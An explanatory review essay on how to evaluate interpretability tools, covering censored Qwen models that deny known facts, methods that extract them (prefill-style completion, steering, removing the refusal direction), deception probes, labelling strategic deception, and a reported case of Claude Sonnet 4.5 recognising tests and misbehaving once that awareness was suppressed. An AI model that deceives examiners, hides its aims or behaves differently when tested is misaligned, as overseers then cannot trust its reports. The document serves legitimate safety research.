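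The suppressed facts are public history, so they can be checked without an interpretability tool. For example, the Chinese authorities detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 over a manifesto called Charter 08. GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on 12 subjects. The researchers selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, set ten aside for development and used the other 90 as the test. To collect more than 1,500 facts that answer the test questions, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had another company's model check them. Language models can share mistakes, but a person could look up any disputed fact.

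Establishing that a censored model knows a particular fact is harder. The models sometimes answer correctly, and they do so more often under methods that supply no information about these subjects. This shows that they know many of the facts, but not all. In some sample answers, Qwen3-32B gets the name of Liu Xiaobo's wife wrong, which looks more like ignorance than censorship.

The researchers tested ways of getting more honest answers from two Qwen models. For each method they collected ten answers per question and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it:

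| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 69% | 27% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76% | 27% |
| Unrelated truthful answers in the prompt | 86% | 50% |
| Text completion without the chat format | 85% | 61% |
| Writing the user's next message | 54% | 18% |
| Training on unrelated honesty data | 77% | 73% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 85% | 40% |
| Removing the direction for refusals | 86% | 43% |

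The last two methods use directions found in the model's activations. They did about as well as the best prompting methods on the larger model and worse on the smaller one. The researchers also looked for clues among SAE latents. One latent for handing out leaflets was active on a question about protests by Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement whose members often hand them out. But most latents only reflected the words in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that SAEs were effective here.

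Having the model write the user's next message did worse than asking it an ordinary question, although it had been one of the best ways to reveal some planted secrets. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, and the larger one usually went on to give another censored answer. The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger models. Having DeepSeek-R1 complete text without the chat format raised its honesty score from 15 to 83 out of 100.

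The successful methods may not make a model generally more honest. Filling the prompt with random earlier conversations also helped, so much of the benefit of the truthful examples may come from weakening the censorship.

### Detecting the false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell the censored models' false answers from their true ones. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, stated more than half the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated at most half the facts. They excluded all other answers.

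The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on truthful and untruthful answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its own answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the censored model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

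The probe was 15 points worse than the model's own judgement on Qwen3-32B and about equal to it on the smaller model. It flagged 43% of the larger model's truthful answers as deceptive. Its main advantage is that it needs less compute, because it doesn't generate any text.

The probes succeeded on censored subjects even though none of their training data concerned those subjects. The researchers trained them on pairs of identical statements, one after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. They take the result as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, which prompting alone would not show. But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers to ten development questions, so their accuracy may vary a lot between sets of questions.

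A censored model is also an easy test case if it judges its own answers accurately when it thinks another model wrote them. A model trying to deceive its examiner might lie about those answers too.

### Why deception is harder to label

To label a censored answer, a tester needs to know that it is false and that the model can give the true one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that strategic deception also requires a belief and an intention. The model must be trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. Nobody has an independent record of what a model believes or intends.

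Behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may understand what its owner will think, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. A model's false answer about Tiananmen Square could also be a learned reflex. Testers could try a similar experiment by changing what the user seems to know, but the censorship labels don't depend on the result.

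Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

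A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, so it may have believed the claim. This also complicates the censorship test, because a model that gives the true account in one context may not believe it in another. Evidence from the activations during the false answer would therefore be valuable.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes this approach, using 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model knowingly said something false. It reports that probes trained on these transcripts detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't mention. But some of the transcripts build on MASK, and most come from simple tests or unrealistic settings. Testers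 still need to establish what the model believed.

Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of deception, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In one CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and gave its popularity as the reason, but it chose the show 30 times out of 30 when it came first in the list and 4 times out of 30 when it came last. Labels from reasoning would also count every unstated deception as honest, so a detector could score well by recognising only the wording a model uses when it states its plan.

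*Did you lie?* (2026) uses written reasoning to verify the beliefs of models trained to lie, and agrees that this is inadequate when the reasoning isn't transparent. Detectors with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The paper also found wrong labels in an existing test where models give incorrect answers to users who state a harmful aim. Smith and colleagues had suspected a problem with an earlier version of that test, because Gemma often gave the wrong answer and then openly explained why.

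Games avoid some of these difficulties because the tester knows the full state of the game. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, a report from an AI safety research organisation, recommends social deception games and rates simple instructed lying as too easy or too unrealistic. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), models bluff about hidden information, guide someone through a maze, give investment advice, sell cars and negotiate offers. Nobody tells them to deceive, and a program labels each action by comparing it with the known state. These labels show that a model misled another player when it had something to gain. But bluffing is part of some games, so the labels don't show whether the model intended to deceive or was playing its assigned role.

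## How would one find out which setting predicts best?

A test setting predicts well if results there match results on the internals that matter for alignment, such as hidden aims, concealed knowledge and the causes of unexpected behaviour. It should rank tools correctly, so that the best tool in the test is also the best at finding a hidden aim. It should also predict whether each tool will work on the hidden aim at all.

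A setting can predict how tools rank without predicting whether they work, or the reverse. Five tools could rank in the same order in both settings and all fail in the second. A test can also predict failure much better than success. If 4 of 20 tools would work on hidden aims, and a test passes those 4 and 8 others, then none of the tools that fail the test would work on hidden aims, but only a third of those that pass would. Success on a test didn't carry over for the Local Interaction Basis, whose advantage on modular addition mostly disappeared on GPT-2 small.

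### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tools and d is the difference between a tool's ranks in the two settings. If the orders are identical, ρ is 1. If one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

Mueller and colleagues' published scores for circuit discovery allow a small trial. The table ranks their ten methods, excluding the random ranking, by AUROC on the known circuit and by CPR for the name task on GPT-2 small. Tied methods share the average of their ranks, which makes the formula slightly approximate.

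| Method | Rank on the known circuit | Rank on GPT-2 small | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| EAP, average activations | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| EAP, learned activations | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mask learning | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| EAP, activations from an altered prompt | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, steps between input embeddings | 6.5 | 2 | 20.25 |
| Information flow routes | 6.5 | 8 | 2.25 |
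| Neuron attribution patching with IG | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Neuron attribution patching | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Exact edge patching | 10 | 1 | 81 |

The last column adds up to 169.5, so

ρ = 1 − 6 · 169.5 / 990 ≈ −0.03

On these figures, results on the known circuit don't predict the order of the methods on GPT-2 small. But exact edge patching accounts for nearly half of the total, and ρ rises to 0.34 without it.

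The choice of ordinary model also matters. GPT-2 small's CMD ranking has a correlation of only about 0.5 with Qwen-2.5's. The known circuit's ranking has a correlation of 0.65 with Qwen's, so the built model looks like a better guide to Qwen than another ordinary model does. Without exact edge patching, the order reverses, with correlations of 0.89 for GPT-2 small and 0.58 for the known circuit. Because the result depends so much on one method, this comparison can't settle which kind of setting predicts better.

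### How many tools would it take?

Three tools can come in 3 · 2 · 1 = 6 orders, so two unrelated settings agree completely one time in six. Five tools have 120 possible orders. Only five of these give a correlation of 0.9 or more, namely the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours. That is a chance of about 4%, which sounds reassuring until a researcher compares several settings. With five unrelated settings, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 by luck is

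1 − (115/120)⁵ ≈ 0.19

It takes many more tools to show that one setting predicts better than another. Statisticians usually compare correlations on a transformed scale:

z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3))

On this scale, correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 differ by 0.55. If we treat the two estimates as independent, we need about 30 tools for that difference to reach two standard errors. Because both estimates share the same target ranking, somewhat fewer tools would usually be enough, but five would still be far too few.

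The test would also need different kinds of tools, since thirty variants of one wouldn't be enough. Seven of the ten methods in the table are versions of attribution patching, so they tend to succeed and fail together.

The tools also have to perform differently on the target. In CHIVE, the test on natural behaviour by Karvonen and colleagues, the three tools did about equally well with Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, and none beat the transcript alone. Their ranking is probably noise, so no test setting could predict it. For now, CHIVE can show only whether a tool that passes in another setting also passes on natural behaviour.

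### Arguments for natural components and for built models

The argument for natural components is that ordinary training produced them. A tool that works on them has handled overlapping features, heads that compensate for one another, and computation left over from other tasks. Test designers don't have to guess which of these properties a realistic test needs.

But the parts we can check are mostly shallow. The encoding is fully known only at the embedding layer, and a reader can answer many of the questions from the prompt alone. Success on these parts may depend on skills that don't help uncover a hidden aim.

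The first argument for built models is that they allow exact scoring. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without compiled models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. When researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502 microprocessor, they got plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. They could tell only because the chip's circuit is fully known, which isn't true of a brain.

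A builder can also change one property and hold the rest fixed, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with the overlap between planted features.

The weakness is that the builder's choices affect the result. Even Lindner and colleagues, who built the compiler, warn that compiled models tend to fit how researchers already think about transformers. A tool built on those assumptions then has an advantage on compiled models that it may not have on other models.

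Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training networks to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights close to natural ones. The builder of a network can't be sure which algorithm it learned through ordinary training, but if the builder forces an algorithm on it, the algorithm or the forcing may be unrealistic. Supporters of such models reply that this is still progress, because it replaces many sources of doubt with one, whether the model is realistic enough. That seems right, but then a higher score on such a benchmark doesn't count as progress by itself.

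Planted behaviours have the same weakness. Szablewski and colleagues kept the submarine quirk, the training method and the strength of the behaviour the same, and changed only how they produced the training data. Models trained on fully synthetic data were consistently harder to interpret. The best results in their study also generally required comparison with an earlier version of the model, and an auditor of a real model may not have a suitable one.

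### Current models or future ones?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, instead recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable and stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. A proxy is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they are closer to the goal.

The team reached this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving their scores on reconstruction and sparsity, but says it learned far more from testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to generalize better to new kinds of data, and they mostly didn't.

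For open-ended exploration, the team prefers current models that do something concerning on their own. It doesn't consider toy models, GPT-2 small or model organisms reliable for this, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. GPT-2 small is an ordinary language model, so the team's criterion here is how far a model is from the most advanced ones, not whether someone built its structure.

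One of Google DeepMind's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This case arose naturally and matters directly for alignment, but the correct answer isn't known. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

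A reply to the post, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, argues that model organisms will often be the better proxy. Future systems may know they are being examined and may work against the examiner, while current models mostly don't. For example, writing the start of a model's reply reveals many secrets today, but a more capable model might notice the trick. Researchers could test this now by training a model to expect the trick, and the result might be the opposite of what they find on ordinary models.

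By the end of the exchange, both sides accept a model organism designed to test one specific property that researchers expect in future models, and both prefer natural settings for open-ended exploration. They still disagree on the default for testing methods. One side wants more work on model organisms, and the other prefers a real model whenever it offers a good proxy.

Their disagreement is partly about which models a setting should predict results for. A natural component in a current model could be the best guide to that model's other internals but a poor guide to a future model that hides its aims. Any claim that a setting predicts well therefore has to name the models it applies to.

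### Which results should carry over?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the theory of causal inference to say when a finding should generalise. They separate three kinds of claim, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. Take a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: a probe can read from some layer whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing the activations at that layer changes how often the model refuses.
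- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish a stronger one. If a tool passes a test of association, such as naming the first letter of a token, that is no reason to trust it about causes. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

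Even evidence of the right kind usually fits several explanations, and a conclusion is secure only if all of them imply it. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from those data which one a direction represents. Absorption raises the same problem, because accurate reconstruction can't show whether an SAE represents "short" and "starts with S" separately.

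Joshi and colleagues use this point to argue against relying on proxy tasks alone. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The tests on planted behaviours often don't rule these out, as the constant signal in the model with false facts about cakes showed. Google DeepMind recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie.

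By this standard, a score alone is a poor candidate for transfer because the conditions it depends on are unstated. A failure with a known cause is a much better candidate. For example, researchers know the conditions that lead to absorption, so they can check whether a new case meets them.

Geng and colleagues provide a rare example of one question tested in both kinds of setting. They altered known circuits in ten InterpBench models and published circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models, always keeping the size the same. They then counted how often a faithfulness score preferred the altered circuit that agreed less often with the full model on new prompts. What replaced the signals outside the circuit made a large difference:

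| Replacement | Wrong preferences, ordinary models | Wrong preferences, InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs | 0.7% to 16.3% |
| Average activations | 6.2% to 24.7% | 1.1% to 21.6% |
| Zeros | 18.6% to 53.4% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

Using zeros did worse than using activations from another prompt on all 14 tasks. A researcher with only the InterpBench models would have correctly predicted this for the ordinary models, but the exact rates varied too much between tasks to predict in the same way. The comparison favours activations from another prompt, since Geng and colleagues also used them to measure agreement on new prompts.

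Replacing outside signals probably causes this result by changing the conditions in which the circuit operates. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score changed to favor the better circuit in 96 of them.

### A study that would decide the matter

A better study would run the same tools in every setting. Existing comparisons usually change the tools, the questions and the measure along with the setting, so nobody can tell which change caused a difference in results. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, but circuit discovery by faithfulness or speed, which makes even the tools hard to compare.

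Before seeing any results, the researchers would fix the list of tools, their settings and the number of calls allowed. They would need around 30 tools from many families. MIB already scores submitted circuits and features on a private test set, which is a useful safeguard. A tool that is also given an earlier version of the model should count as a separate tool, since its task is easier.

Next, they would separate the origin of a structure from how easily a reader could guess the answer. Current tests tend to mix the two, because many natural components concern facts visible in the prompt and most planted behaviours concern hidden ones. A fair comparison needs all four combinations:

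| | The answer follows from the prompt | The answer is not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The first letter of " short" | A historical fact that a censored model knows but denies |
| Built for the test | Whether a token is "x" in a compiled model | The secret word of a model organism |

The questions should also be the same in each setting: what an activation contains, which part of the model carries that information, and which change would alter the output. Not every tool suits every question. An SAE, for example, has little to find in a compiled model, so each correlation should use only the tools that ran in both settings.

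Every score should be the gain over a language model given only the prompt or transcript, with a randomised network as a further check. Otherwise a setting could appear to predict well only because the same easy guesses work both there and in the cases it is meant to predict.

The researchers would install each planted behaviour in several ways and match how often it occurs. Szablewski and colleagues also had an investigator read the models' ordinary answers, and excluded models whose quirk was too obvious. They checked models with one quirk for signs of another to estimate how often they would score a quirk as found by accident. The researchers would also need to check the models for damage. Wang and colleagues list what earlier studies measured, and the only measurement listed for the hidden-objective game and the Lottery is how often the behaviour occurred.

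The hardest part is finding a target to predict, because nobody knows the correct answer for a hidden aim that arose naturally. CHIVE's measured causes are one substitute. Another is to record the tools' claims about a real, unexplained behaviour and wait until someone finds the cause, for instance in faulty training data. Researchers should split these cases in half and rank the tools on each half. If the two rankings disagree, the target is too noisy for any setting to predict.

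They could then calculate ρ between each test setting and the target, repeat the calculation with one family of tools left out at a time, and count how often passes and failures carried over to the target. If both settings with hidden answers predicted the target well and both settings with visible answers did not, then whether a structure was natural or built would matter less than whether the answer was hidden. If both natural settings predicted better than the built ones, that would support the argument from ordinary training.

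To address the dispute about future models, the researchers could store the results and repeat only the target part on a later generation of models. This would test whether the settings predict how tools perform on models that did not exist when the researchers ran the original tests.
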